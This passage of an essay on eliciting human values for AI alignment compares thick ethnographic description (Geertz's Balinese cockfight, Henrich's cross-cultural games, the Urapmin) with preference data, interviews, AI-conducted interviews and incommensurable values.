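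Descombes (2002), in *A confusion of tongues*, explains how Ryle's levels of description fit together. A soldier ordered to lower his arms obeys by lowering them, and he cannot obey without doing some specific thing. "He obeyed" is therefore a thicker description than "he lowered his arms", and it is true only if the thinner one is also true. The sequence of the levels matters too. A soldier who hurries to carry out an order to dig a hole is doing something different from a soldier ordered to dig quickly, even if they dig at the same speed.

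One description is thicker than another if it adds the purpose, rule or relationship that makes the act what it is. Extra detail is not enough. "She pushed a black phone under a green cushion at a quarter past four" is no thicker than "she hid the phone", but "she let her brother think she had missed his call" is much thicker than either.

Thick description is also not the same as qualitative description. An annotator's comment that a reply "sounds nice" is qualitative but thin. Counting how many requests for money the woman avoided last year produces a number, but the person counting had to know which calls were requests and which ones she missed deliberately.

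Descombes also argues that a thick description is still a description. "The child eats his soup reluctantly" can be true or false, just as "the child eats his soup" can. He thinks Geertz lost sight of this by treating ethnography as interpretation throughout, like a critic's reading of a text. The difference matters for evidence about values because other people can check a description against the facts, but it is harder to say what would prove a reading wrong.

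### The Balinese cockfight

The best-known example of the approach is Geertz's 1972 essay *Deep Play* (Geertz, 2005). The essay describes how he and his wife arrived in a Balinese village of about 500 people in 1958. The villagers ignored them until about ten days later, when police raided an illegal cockfight and the couple ran away with everyone else. The next morning the villagers teased them about it and began to talk to them.

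On a thin description, two cocks with steel spurs four or five inches long fight until one dies, while men bet on the result. The owners make a central bet with each other, always at even money, and relatives and allies contribute to the stake. Around the ring, spectators shout offers for side bets, which are never at even money. The odds run from 10–9 to 2–1, with the backer of the favourite risking more. It seems odd that people treat the cocks as evenly matched in the central bet but not in the side bets.

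Geertz explains this by the size of the central bet. Nobody wants to risk 500 ringgits at even money on the weaker bird, so before a big fight the men match the cocks carefully and may set the stronger one's spur at a worse angle. Side bettors then accept odds closer to even. He had reliable figures for 57 fights. The central bet averaged 85 ringgits, when a labourer earned about 3 a day. Favourites won 19 of the 29 fights with central bets under 40 ringgits, but only 7 of the 14 with bets over 100. The pattern fits his explanation, but 14 fights are so few that favourites would win 7 or fewer about one time in six even if their chance of winning were the same as in small fights.

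The philosopher Jeremy Bentham used the term "deep play" for gambling at stakes so high that it is irrational. Someone who bets half a fortune at even odds stands to lose more happiness than they could gain. Geertz argues that Balinese men accept such bets on cockfights because they are also risking their standing in front of people they know. A man almost never bets against a cock from his own kin group, and in a big fight he nearly always backs it. If his kin are not involved, he backs their allies, and against outsiders he backs his village. When his loyalties are evenly divided, he tends to leave for a cup of coffee to avoid betting. The word for a bet against one's own side also means "pardon me", and such a bet in a big fight can formally start a feud.

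An economist who treated these bets as forecasts would misread many of them, since a man may back his cousin's bird even if he doubts it will win. Preference data can be misread in the same way when annotators choose the reply they think the client wants. A complete record of wagers would contain only some layers of the account.

| Part of the account | Would a record of wagers contain it? |
|---|---|
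| Central bets are even and side bets are at odds | Yes |
| Bigger central bets go with closer fights | Yes, if it included the results |
| Men back their kin | Only if someone added their family ties |
| A man leaves to avoid taking sides | No, because he makes no bet |
| A bet against one's own side can open a feud | No |
| Beating a rival matters more than the money | No |

In some respects the record would be better than the ethnography. Geertz admits that one person in a shouting crowd could not record the side bets precisely, and he wished for film, several observers and a decision theorist. He also gives no figures for how often men backed their kin. A researcher could calculate them from a few thousand recorded bets and a list of relatives.

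### The same games in 15 societies

The cockfight is a single case that Geertz did not set up as a test. *In Search of Homo Economicus* (2001), by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and colleagues, provides a stronger test of whether meaning changes what a choice shows. It reports on economic games in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. Researchers who already knew these groups had people play for real stakes, typically worth a day's wages or more.

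In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money with another, who does not know the proposer's identity. The second player can accept the division or refuse it, in which case both get nothing. People who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, so proposers would offer as little as possible. Students in industrial societies offer about 44% on average. Across the 15 societies studied, the average offer ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. Most Machiguenga offers were low, yet players refused only 1 of the 21.

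Among the Au and the Gnau of Papua New Guinea, many players of the ultimatum game offered more than half the money, and others often turned these generous offers down. The researchers proposed that these choices reflected local customs of gift-giving. In these societies, someone who accepts a gift, even an unwanted one, takes on a debt that the giver can call in later, and a large gift puts the recipient in a subordinate position. Without this context, the choices suggest confusion or indifference to money. Economists usually interpret a refusal in this game as punishment for a stingy offer. If the researchers were right, an Au player could refuse for a different reason, to avoid owing a generous person.

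The Orma, a herding people in Kenya, played a public goods game, in which each player decides how much to put into a common pot, and the experimenter increases the total and shares it out equally. The players themselves likened it to *harambee*, the village fundraising that pays for things such as schools, and named it the *harambee* game. On average they contributed 58% of their money. Richer households are expected to give more to a *harambee*, and the anthropologist Jean Ensminger found that richer players gave more in this game but did not make higher offers in the ultimatum game.

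The Orma explanation has better support than the gift-debt explanation. The Orma made the comparison themselves when they encountered the game, and the custom implies a pattern that researchers could look for in the contributions. The researchers proposed the gift-debt explanation to account for refusals they had already seen. It is plausible, but somebody who knows a society well can usually find a custom that fits a surprising result. A stronger test would have been to predict which players would refuse, such as those already in debt to others.

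Henrich's team also compared whole societies. Offers tended to be higher where people traded more in markets and where their livelihood depended more on cooperating with people outside the family, whereas age, sex and wealth explained little. At first the team relied on its own rankings of the societies. For a second round of games, published in 2010, it measured market involvement by the share of their food that households bought, and again found higher offers where that share was larger.

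It took both methods to get this far. The games exposed refusals that a fieldworker might never have been able to count, and fieldwork suggested what the refusals might mean. Without information about gifts and debts, a developer who found similar choices in a preference dataset would probably treat them as noise.

### Judging pictures of one's own culture

In *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, Qadri, Díaz and colleagues at Google (2025) applied the idea of thickness to AI evaluation by studying how people judge images. They worked with 11 people in Sri Lanka, 11 in Pakistan and 15 in India. Participants wrote prompts about their own cultures, such as a request for Punjabi women in front of a mosque in Lahore, and commented individually on the resulting images. They then discussed the images in workshops of about four hours. The researchers left "good" and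 "representation" undefined so that participants could say what they meant by them.

Accuracy was only one of the five standards that the team identified in these comments.

| Standard | What a participant might ask | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrectness | Is this real object drawn wrongly? | Sri Lanka's Lotus Tower had the wrong form |
| Missingness | What should be here but is not? | Images of Sri Lanka, an island, had no beaches |
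| Specificity | Does this belong to my group or to a similar one? | A sari looked Marathi |
| Coherence | Would these things occur together? | Women at a protest venue in Pakistan wore jewellery, as if at a picnic |
| Connotation | What does the image imply about us? | Every Pakistani man had a beard |

A developer would learn little about most of these complaints from an accuracy score alone. One Sri Lankan gave an image of a family two out of five because the mother looked European and a boy seemed to be wearing a sari, though the children's clothes and the older person looked right.

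The discussions also revealed disagreements about what a good image should do. Some Pakistani participants wanted images to show women in Western clothes, to counter the idea that the country is backward. Another participant said she would wear a crop top but would not expect to see one in a picture of a bazaar. A participant from Kashmir pointed out that adding Muslim women in hijabs might count as diversity elsewhere, but in Kashmir it showed only the majority. She wanted to see Muslim women without hijabs and women who were not Muslim. Two annotators could therefore both give an image a low score for lack of diversity but want opposite corrections.

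Qadri and colleagues did not collect ordinary ratings from a comparison group, so their study does not measure how much a rating scale misses. They recruited people for variety, through local research partners, so they cannot say how common any view is. Group discussion can change opinions as well as reveal them. That helped when people from different parts of Pakistan learned how others celebrate the festival of Nauroz, but a confident speaker could also sway the others.

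A developer could now write survey questions about all five standards. Some judgments would still be hard to capture, because participants who knew an image was wrong often struggled to say why and spoke of its "vibe". The team accepts that simple ratings suit questions such as whether a tower has the right shape, and wants thick evaluations to supplement them. It leaves open how developers should use the results to change a model.

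### The call for thick alignment

The sociologist Alondra Nelson has called for "thick alignment", which would involve studying how values arise in people's lives and what they mean before trying to build them into AI. Schmer-Galunder (2026), in *Culture in the Code*, contrasts this with "thin alignment", in which developers optimise for measures of behaviour without their context. She argues that behaviour alone does not reveal what a gift or a purchase means to the people involved, so a system that learns from behaviour can miss their values.

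Her example of the gift, which she takes from the anthropologist Marcel Mauss, applies well to the woman in Kenya. Something is a gift partly because the recipient waits before giving anything back. If the woman's brother paid her children's school fees and she sent him the same sum the next morning, she would be treating his help as a loan. A dataset of transfers might show only that each had paid the other the same amount.

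Schmer-Galunder also objects that optimisation assumes more is always better, whereas courage or justice requires the right amount for the situation. This argument is weaker against reward models, because a model can give its highest score to a moderate reply, such as advice to send part of the money. Her stronger point is that a measure can stop reflecting the value it stood for when we optimise for it, as when a reward model gives confident answers high scores whether or not they are right.

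In her proposal, Schmer-Galunder says more about what to avoid than what to do. She calls one to three years of fieldwork impractical for this purpose and describes her conclusion as a reorientation, not a roadmap. Workshops like those in South Asia are a more practical option, and some researchers have begun to ask language models to write thick descriptions.

People can also distort thick accounts when they retell them. In Schmer-Galunder's version of the cockfight, two owners bet equal sums although one bird is visibly outmatched, which makes the wager look economically irrational. Geertz reports nearly the opposite, that the men take the most trouble to match the birds evenly when the stakes are highest. A reader can spot the mistake partly because Geertz counted how often favourites won.

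### Whose meanings?

In his 1986 essay *Hermes' Dilemma*, the anthropologist Vincent Crapanzano objected that Geertz attributes feelings to "the Balinese" without showing who had them. Geertz writes that the winning owner feels a mixture of emotions, including "aesthetic disgust, and cannibal joy", when he takes the dead bird home to eat. Crapanzano asked which Balinese man felt this and how anyone could know. Geertz also compares the cockfight to *King Lear* and *Macbeth*, and calls it a story the Balinese tell themselves about themselves. Crapanzano suspected that the people at the ringside saw it only as a cockfight.

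As a partial answer, Geertz reports that villagers could explain most of the rules about kin and status in roughly his own terms, and that almost every Balinese he asked compared cockfighting to playing with fire without getting burned. This supports his account of the betting, but not his comparison with Shakespeare. He concedes that the Balinese do not explicitly state his explanation of deep play.

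He also asks readers to take 17 observations about betting and status on trust, saying that he will "simply pronounce" them to be facts and leave out the examples and numbers to save space. *Deeper Play* (2015), a critique of the essay, notes that it contains very little description of particular events after its opening pages, and therefore questions the essay's reputation as a model of fieldwork. Even readers who accept all 17 observations have reason to be wary of the phrase "the Balinese", because women on the island did not fight cocks or even watch.

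A developer who trained a model on this essay as a statement of Balinese values would be relying heavily on one American's interpretation. Other anthropologists can check such an account by returning to the place, though they sometimes reach a different interpretation. A preference dataset has a modest advantage because people other than the researcher made the choices, even if nobody knows why they made them.

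Some anthropologists have defended thin description for related reasons. Qadri and colleagues cite John Jackson, who regards it as a necessary but insufficient starting point. In his 2013 book *Thin Description*, about a community of African Americans who settled in Israel, Jackson also warned that thick description can tempt ethnographers to believe they understand people better than those people understand themselves. On this view, a thin account can be more honest because its gaps are easier to see.

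Annelise Riles, who studied women's organisations and their networks in Fiji, pointed out the limits of thick description when a subject is spread across many places. A chatbot with users in a hundred countries is an extreme case, since no team could live with even a small fraction of those users. A thin record of their choices could still show where people do something unexpected, such as refusing generous offers, which would help fieldworkers decide where to go.

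## Elicitation interviews and the reasons behind a choice

An interviewer can ask someone about a choice in an hour. The woman in western Kenya, for example, may be able to say why she pushed her phone under the cushion. Skilled interviewers rarely start by asking why, because the sudden question tends to produce a short, respectable answer. They first find out how the person describes the situation in their own words.

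### From an answer to its grounds

The anthropologist James Spradley described three kinds of question in *The Ethnographic Interview* (1979). Descriptive questions ask for an account of something familiar, such as a typical day or the last time something happened, and the interviewer listens for the person's own terms. Structural questions ask what belongs under a term, for example what kinds of request there are. Contrast questions ask how those kinds differ, which often reveals the person's criteria for telling them apart. Spradley advised asking how people use a word rather than what it means, since most people find it easier to give examples than definitions.

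Laddering starts from a distinction of this kind. The interviewer asks which side the person prefers and why that matters, then keeps asking why until the person names something they value for its own sake. Psychologists developed the technique in the 1960s, and market researchers later adopted it. In a well-known example from market research, a woman liked strongly flavoured crisps because she ate fewer of them, which helped her keep her figure and think well of herself.

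In this invented exchange, an interviewer asks the Kenyan woman about the last time her brother called to ask for money. "He said he was stuck," she says. "I told him I would see." The interviewer asks what kinds of request she gets, and she names "stuck", "school" and "business". Asked how "stuck" differs from "business", she says that a "stuck" request is finished when she pays, but a "business" request comes back. She would rather pay for "stuck", and the interviewer asks why that matters. "With business I become his bank," she says. The interviewer asks what would be wrong with that, and she answers that a bank has customers, but he is her brother.

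A comparison task would have recorded that she prefers one kind of request to another. The interview also shows what she means by her words, what she is unwilling to do and what she is trying to protect. These details would change the advice. Many annotators might favour a reply suggesting a written loan with a repayment date, because it sounds like a fair compromise. She would consider it the worst option, because it would mean treating her brother like a customer.

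Interviewers disagree about how much to rely on "why" questions. Tavory thinks people are relatively dependable when they describe how something happened, with whom and in what order, because most people roughly remember how they found their first job or met their partner. Asking "how" also uncovers things people considered but didn't do, such as a loan that the Kenyan woman nearly made. But he concedes that any account of how something happened includes some of the why, and that interviewers who asked only about process would lose much of the meaning they came for. Laddering depends on "why" questions, which are riskier. Each one assumes that a further reason exists, and someone who has been asked "why" four times may offer a noble-sounding value to end the questioning.

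### Decision trees

The anthropologist Christina Gladwin used interviews to predict choices. Her method, ethnographic decision tree modelling, produces a set of yes-or-no questions that lead to a choice. A researcher could apply it to the Kenyan case like this:

1. Pick one decision with clear alternatives, such as sending a brother money or not sending it.
2. Interview perhaps 20 women, some who sent money and some who did not. Ask each what she did last time, and what was different on an occasion when she did the opposite.
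3. Draw a tree for each woman, with her own criteria as the questions and her choice at the end of each branch.
4. Merge the individual trees into one that fits everyone interviewed.
5. Put the questions in the merged tree to new women, follow their answers to the end of a branch and compare the result with what they did.
6. Count the errors, go back to the women whom the tree got wrong, revise it and test it on other people.

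The first question in the merged tree might be whether anyone is ill. If so, the woman sends money. If not, the next questions are whether her own children's fees are paid and then whether the request is for business.

Researchers who use the method often report that their trees predict 80% to 90% of choices in the test group. Gery Ryan and Russell Bernard published a harder test in 2006. They tested a tree about recycling drink cans, built from a small set of interviews, on a national sample of Americans. It matched about 85% of the choices people reported.

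A success rate like this should be compared with a baseline. If 80 of 100 women sent money, a researcher who predicted that all of them did would be right 80% of the time without interviewing anyone. The recycling test relied on people's own reports, and people may overstate how often they recycle. Even a tree that predicts well may not describe how people think, because a different set of questions could sort people the same way.

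The method's errors are still easier to investigate than a reward model's. When a tree mispredicts a woman's choice, the researcher can ask her what it left out, but developers have no similar way to learn why a reward model mispredicted an annotator's choice. However, each tree covers only one decision, while chatbot users ask about millions of different ones.

### The widow who eats fish

In *Culture and moral development*, Shweder, Mahapatra and Miller (1987) asked people to rank acts by how serious they were and then explain their rankings. They interviewed adults and children aged five to thirteen from Brahman and "Untouchable" families in the Hindu temple town of Bhubaneswar, in eastern India, and from Jewish and Christian families in Hyde Park, the university neighbourhood of Chicago. They drew up the list of 39 acts after preliminary fieldwork, so it included offences that an American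 researcher would not have thought of, such as an eldest son having his hair cut the day after his father's death or a widow eating fish two or three times a week.

Most Americans saw nothing wrong with the widow's diet, but people in Bhubaneswar considered it a serious offence. The rankings alone would show how much the two groups disagreed but not why. A developer might guess that the reason was a religious food taboo, a wish to control women or concern for the widow's health.

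People in Bhubaneswar explained that fish is a "hot" food that stirs sexual appetite. A widow who eats it may be tempted into an affair, which would betray the husband she is still bound to and offend his spirit. Someone who knows this can predict judgments that were not on the list. Meat should also be wrong for her if people think of it as hot, and a bland vegetable dish should not be. A model trained only on the ranking could not predict which other foods to treat like fish, or whether the rule applied to a widow in Chicago.

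The reasons people gave also became evidence in a dispute that their rankings could not have settled. The psychologist Elliot Turiel had argued that people everywhere, even young children, distinguish moral rules, which concern harm, rights and justice, from conventions that a community could change. In *Robust Cultural Pluralism* (2013), an interview with Séamus Power, Shweder described the Bhubaneswar study as a challenge to the claim that this distinction is universal. People there treated rules about food and mourning as binding, much as Americans treat rules about harm. Turiel and his colleagues replied that a widow who offends her husband's spirit is harming someone, if one believes that the dead can suffer. On their reading, both groups value avoiding harm but hold different factual beliefs about who can be harmed.

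Asking people why cannot fully settle which of these readings is right, but it reveals them, and follow-up questions can help. An interviewer could ask whether eating the fish would still be wrong if the husband's spirit could not know about it. Someone who said yes would be basing their judgment on more than harm.

Shweder and his colleagues later sorted moral reasons into three groups: autonomy (harm, rights and justice), community (duties and roles) and divinity (purity and sacred order). For *Moral divisions within countries between orthodoxy and progressivism*, Jensen interviewed 80 people aged 35 to 55 in India and the United States. In both countries, progressive participants gave more reasons based on autonomy and orthodox participants gave more based on divinity, a difference that a developer who knew only a user's country would miss.

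Scoring people's reasons can also distort them. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg asked people whether a man named Heinz should steal a drug to save his dying wife, and graded their reasons on a six-stage scale that ended in universal principles. *Culture and the quest for universal principles in moral reasoning* (Sachdeva, Singh and Medin, 2011) describes two children's answers. Jake was certain that Heinz should steal the drug, because life matters more than anything else. Amy considered what the wife's survival meant to her husband, and added that she might think differently in another context. Kohlberg's scale would place her at a middle stage because she attended to relationships. Under the same system, Buddhist monks in Ladakh scored lower than laypeople. The interviewers asked open questions, but lost much of what they heard by reducing the answers to a score.

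### Predicting people from a two-hour interview

Researchers can now test how much they can learn about a person from an interview by giving the transcript to a language model and asking it to predict that person's other answers. Park, Zou and colleagues reported the largest such test in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, first released in 2024 and revised in 2026. An AI system interviewed 1,052 American adults by voice for about two hours each, using a script from the American Voices Project, an existing study of life in the United States. The script starts by asking people to tell the story of their lives.

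Participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances, and took a personality test. They also played five economic games, such as deciding how to split $5 with a stranger. They knew that one of the games would determine a cash bonus. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

The researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 one kind of information about a person at a time and asked it to answer as that person would. When that information was survey answers, they withheld the answer it was predicting. They also dropped 27 survey questions that nearly duplicated interview questions, leaving 150.

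| What the model knew about the person | Survey answers matched | Personality (correlation) | Paid games (average error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, gender, race and politics | 60.4% | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Other survey and personality answers | 69.3% | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Interview and survey | 72.8% | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.95 | 0.21 |

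Giving everybody the sample's most common answer to each survey question would have matched 59.3% of answers, so demographic facts added only about one percentage point. Participants' short written self-descriptions added nothing. The interview and the survey each added about nine points to the demographic result, and together they added twelve. Each must therefore have contained something useful that the other lacked or that the model could not extract from it. Interviews did better on work, religion, class and well-being, and surveys on the sections about attitudes.

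The test is itself mostly a survey, so the near-tie does not show that interviews and surveys reveal equally much about values. The survey condition had an advantage because the model was given the person's other answers to the same questionnaire. Some of that advantage seems to have been specific to the day people answered. When Park and colleagues scored the same predictions against the answers people gave two weeks later, interviews led 68.5% to 67.7%.

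Depth also added little to the test score. With a random 80% of each transcript removed, the model still matched 67.1% of answers, keeping about three quarters of the gain from the full interview. Bullet-point summaries did almost as well as the original words, at 68.7%. A multiple-choice question about gun permits may need only a rough idea of someone's politics, in which case whatever else the person said about guns cannot raise the score. These results suggest developers could shorten interviews if they only want to predict survey answers. The removed 80% may still be useful for other purposes, such as advising the person.

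The interviews often revealed little about participants' values. For 200 participants, the researchers had the model check whether each transcript contained the answer to each survey question. It found the answer stated or implied for 70% of questions about facts and behaviour. For questions about social and moral attitudes, the figure was only 24%, and the answer was stated outright for just 1%. This is partly because the script has far more questions about people's lives than about their moral views. An interviewer who used contrast questions and laddering to explore a moral choice would collect different material, but nobody in this study tried that.

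No one checked the model's reasons either. It could use a man's description of himself as very liberal to correctly predict that he opposes the death penalty, even if he opposes it because his cousin was wrongly convicted. Both explanations fit his survey answer, but they support different predictions about a new case.

For the paid games, no kind of information improved the predictions. Guessing the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, about as good as any of the simulations, while people repeating the games had an error of 0.21. The model's choices tended to be closer than people's to those that earn the most money. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal how people see themselves without showing how they act when money or reputation is at stake. This gap between self-description and behavior underlies Jerolmack and Khan's "attitudinal fallacy". Surveys did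 no better, so the result gives no reason to prefer them. The games may also have had too little to do with what the interviews and surveys covered. No transcript stated how the person would play, and the model identified evidence for inferring it in only 5.5% of cases.

Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, simulated people over 50 in France, Germany and Spain. The simulations showed more realistic attitudes to money when based on about 175 survey answers per person than when based on demographics. Those based on demographics clustered around the average and gave too few wrong answers to factual questions. Some of the benefit of interviews may therefore come from having more information about a person, whatever its format.

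Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, warn that a model can reproduce the answers to every question while combining them in ways no real person does. They tested only demographic prompts. In the study by Park and colleagues, richer information reduced a similar problem but didn't remove it. The average correlation between two survey answers was 0.36 in the demographic simulations, 0.21 in simulations that used both interviews and surveys, and 0.12 among the participants. Even with the richer information, the simulated people were more consistent in their opinions than real ones, which matters for learning how a person's values conflict.

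Everyone in the sample lived in the United States and spoke English in the interview. After designing the study and collecting the data, several of the researchers founded or took stakes in companies that simulate people with AI.

### Can an AI system do the interviewing?

The 1,052 interviews took about 2,100 hours, more than a year of full-time work for one person. The AI interviewer read out each scripted question, then decided whether to follow up or move on, within the researchers' time limit. It asked an average of 82 follow-up questions per interview. To keep track of a long conversation, it took short notes about the person and used them to choose its questions.

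Before the main study, the team compared 25 pilot interviews by the AI system with 10 by people. Simulations built from the two sets predicted survey answers equally well, and the team judged the transcripts to be of comparable quality. But the pilot was small, and no one outside the team judged the transcripts. Survey prediction is also a weak test of interview quality, because simulations built from a fifth of a transcript do almost as well as those built from all of it.

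Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI interview?*, randomly assigned 41 university students to a text-chat interview about asking for academic help, led by either an AI system or one of two trained but non-expert interviewers. Students knew which kind of interviewer they had. Both kinds used the same guide and instructions, which included avoiding leading questions.

| Average per interview | AI | Human |
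|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 31 | 14 |
| Characters written by the student | 3,244 | 1,968 |
| Characters per answer | 112 | 150 |
| Specificity of answers (1 to 5) | 3.6 | 3.8 |

The AI system's interviews yielded about 65% more text than human interviews of similar length, largely because it took 3 seconds to produce a question and the human interviewers took 39. Human interviewers drew longer answers, but with so few students that difference could be chance. Any difference in specificity could also be chance, though the data are compatible with a human advantage of up to 0.7 points. Five of the 20 students interviewed by the AI system skipped a total of 22 questions, while none of the 21 interviewed by people skipped any. Those who skipped questions may have found it easier to refuse a machine, or grown tired of its questions, since it often kept probing until it reached the limit.

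The model was very small by current standards, so a more capable one might do better. The team also discarded the AI system's first four interviews because it repeated questions and, in one case, wrote long passages about something else. But typing removes much of what a good human interviewer relies on, such as tone of voice and comfortable silences. Guven and colleagues do not claim that AI can replace experts, and they expect human interviewers to do better face to face.

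Other studies compare AI interviewers with each other or ask participants how the interview felt. In *InterviewPlayground*, Ivey, Liang and colleagues (2026) had five AI interviewers repeat three published interview studies with 450 people. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) reports on participants' comfort and convenience, but cautions that such ratings don't measure the depth or accuracy of the answers. Some developers have used chatbots to interview people about their values, as in the "moral graph" project, but none of these experiments tested whether a chatbot draws out a person's moral reasons as well as a skilled human interviewer.

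### Leading questions

An interviewer can unintentionally lead someone to give a reason they didn't have. A sample screen from the chat interface that Guven and colleagues built shows a participant who first thought about the green transition at about 20. The next question is what specific event or experience at that age led to it. There may have been none, but a cooperative person will look for one.

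Sympathetic replies can also be leading. In a transcript that Park and colleagues published, a participant describes untreated depression at high school, and the AI interviewer replies that it sounds like "a particularly challenging yet formative time", though the participant had not called it formative. If the participant used the word later in the interview, a researcher could not be sure whether it was their own or the interviewer's. The AI system also spoke almost as much as the participants did, about 5,400 words to their 6,500, partly because it read out 99 scripted questions. Another risk is that its notes include inferences as well as facts. If a participant mentions enjoying nature in New Hampshire, the system might note that the person is "outdoorsy" and choose later questions to match.

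Human interviewers also lead people toward particular answers, but each does it differently, while a single AI system used in a thousand interviews could push everyone the same way. That consistency also makes the problem easier to study, because researchers can change one question, repeat the interviews with other people and see whether the answers shift.

### Reasons after the fact

Even a neutral question may get an answer that has little to do with why the person made the choice. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but they said they chose it for its quality, and none mentioned its position. The annotators in Wu's experiment did something similar when they defended answers they had not chosen.

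Some psychologists think moral reasons are often of this kind. Sachdeva and colleagues describe how theories after Kohlberg's increasingly treated moral judgments as fast intuitions and the stated reasons as largely irrelevant to them. Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues interviewed Brazilians and Americans about acts that were offensive but harmed nobody, such as cleaning a toilet with a flag. How much an act bothered people predicted their moral judgments better than whether they thought it was harmful. An article in The Psychologist sets out the opposing view, that harm is the core of moral judgment and that people perceive a victim even when the researcher has tried to remove one. On that account, someone who says that cleaning a toilet with the flag harms the nation is reporting harm they perceive rather than inventing a reason.

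Interviews also shape the stories people tell. Tavory points out that people want to present themselves favourably, and that they make themselves the main character because the interviewer keeps asking about them. The Kenyan woman might say "I decided not to send it" when her mother-in-law made the decision.

A reason that did not cause a choice can still reveal a value. The woman may say she refused because of her children's school fees when she was really annoyed with her brother that Friday. Her answer would still show that she considers school fees a good enough reason to refuse a brother, and annoyance a poor one. Knowing this may be more useful than knowing her actual motive for a chatbot advising her, but less useful for predicting what she will do next Friday.

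An interviewer can check a stated reason by changing the facts. If a woman says she didn't send her brother money because she had fees to pay, the interviewer can ask whether she would send it if the fees were already paid. If she says no, the fees were at most part of the reason, and the interviewer can ask what else is stopping her. A yes supports her stated reason only modestly, because it is still a prediction about herself. What she does when the fees are paid and her brother rings again is a stronger test.

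## Value conflicts and refusals to choose

Changing the facts does not always lead to a choice. Suppose an interviewer asks the woman in western Kenya what she would do if her savings could pay for her daughter's school year or her brother's operation, but not both. She might say that she would be equally happy with either, that she does not know enough to decide, or that neither is better although they are far from equal. She might also object to the question because she thinks a decent person does not weigh a child against a brother. A comparison task would turn any of these responses into a choice of A or B.

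### Neither better nor equal

Values are incommensurable when people cannot place them on a common scale, though philosophers define the term in several ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* applies it to two options when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. The philosopher Joseph Raz gave the example of someone choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist, where neither seems better. If the two careers were exactly equal, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but it does not seem to be.

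This is the small-improvement argument. For the Kenyan woman, it would run like this:

1. Paying for school seems neither better nor worse than paying for the operation.
2. School with a free textbook is slightly better than school without one.
3. School with the textbook still does not seem better than the operation.
4. So school and the operation were not equal to begin with.

Someone who is indifferent behaves differently. If two shops sell the same sugar at the same price, that person will buy from whichever one takes a shilling off.

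However, the test does not rule out ignorance. If the woman does not know how ill her brother is, a textbook will not help her decide, even though one option may be much better. An interviewer could check by supplying the missing facts. If she chooses the operation as soon as she hears that he could die without it, she lacked information.

Some philosophers think ignorance explains every apparent case of incommensurability. Others attribute these cases to vagueness, since "better" may have borderline cases just as "bald" does. Chang (2002) argues in *The possibility of parity* for a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls "on a par". Mozart and Michelangelo, for example, may be on a par in creativity. Developers don't have to settle this dispute, but the explanations call for different advice. If the woman lacks facts, a chatbot should ask about the operation. If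 the options are on a par, either choice is reasonable, and the chatbot could help her commit to one.

A single score for each option cannot represent cases where a person neither prefers one option nor values both equally, because two numbers are either equal or one is higher. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call these cases "preferential gaps" and cite experiments from 2019 and 2023 as evidence that people have them.

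Forcing people to choose can even produce a ranking that none of them holds. Suppose reply A recommends school, reply A+ is the same reply with a useful addition, and reply B recommends the operation. Suppose also that 90% of annotators prefer A+ to A, but nobody can rank either of them against B, so those choices split evenly. With equal numbers of each comparison, Bradley-Terry scoring ranks A+ above B and B above A, and predicts that A+ will beat B 64% of the time and B will beat A just as often.

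### Two moralities among the Urapmin

In the early 1990s, the anthropologist Joel Robbins did fieldwork on a years-long conflict of values among the Urapmin, a community of about 400 people in Papua New Guinea who had become Christians in a revival in 1977. The subtitle of his 2004 book, *Becoming Sinners*, refers to their "moral torment".

In the older Urapmin morality, as Robbins describes it, a good person respects other people's claims but also needs some wilfulness, for instance to arrange a marriage or start a garden. The Christianity they adopted condemns wilfulness and anger as sins. The Urapmin gave up their old religion but still married, gardened and shared food through relationships that the older morality governed, so they could hardly live an ordinary life without sinning. Howell adds in *Conviction of Sin, Hope for Redemption*, a review of Robbins's book, that they no longer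 had the old rites for cleansing themselves.

The Urapmin discussed these problems constantly. *Between Reproduction and Freedom* (Robbins, 2007) describes a long conversation after church about shame, which they generally counted as a sin. Shame was keeping most young women from preaching. The people present began to separate good shame, which follows being caught doing wrong, from bad shame, which makes people afraid to do what they should. A survey that asked whether shame was good or bad would have missed this distinction, which they were still working out.

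Suppose a survey asked 100 Urapmin whether a man should press his claim to a garden or let it go to avoid anger, and 60 said he should let it go. A developer might infer that the community contained 60 committed Christians and 40 traditionalists, and train a reward model for each group. On Robbins's account, most of the 100 would feel drawn to both moralities and might feel guilty whichever answer they gave. Separate models would not help, because the conflict is within each person. Someone might also answer one way in church and another in the garden, and a consistency check would mark them as an unreliable annotator.

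Distress does not prove that values are incommensurable. People who accept a single strict morality also suffer when they fall short of it. The philosopher James Griffin points out that someone can regret losing something irreplaceable even after choosing what they know to be the better option. The stronger evidence that the Urapmin had two moralities is that they still depended on conduct their church condemned.

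Robbins also thinks that Christianity brought them a new value, individualism, because God judges each person alone. Some scholars reply that Christianity is not individualist, or that it fosters relationships at least as much as individualism. In *Dumont's hierarchical dynamism* (2015), Robbins tries to reframe the dispute by looking at how relations between values change. The outcome would affect what we call one of the competing values more than the evidence that they competed.

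### Putting a number on Yavapai land

For more than 40 years, the US Bureau of Reclamation, a federal agency that builds dams, planned to build Orme Dam where the Salt and Verde rivers meet in Arizona. The dam would have flooded most of the Fort McDowell reservation, home to about 400 people, most of them Yavapai. *Legally Mediated Identity* (Espeland, 1994) describes how planners tried to include these people's values in the decision and why many residents objected. Espeland, a sociologist, worked on the bureau's study for a year as a social analyst and did fieldwork on the reservation.

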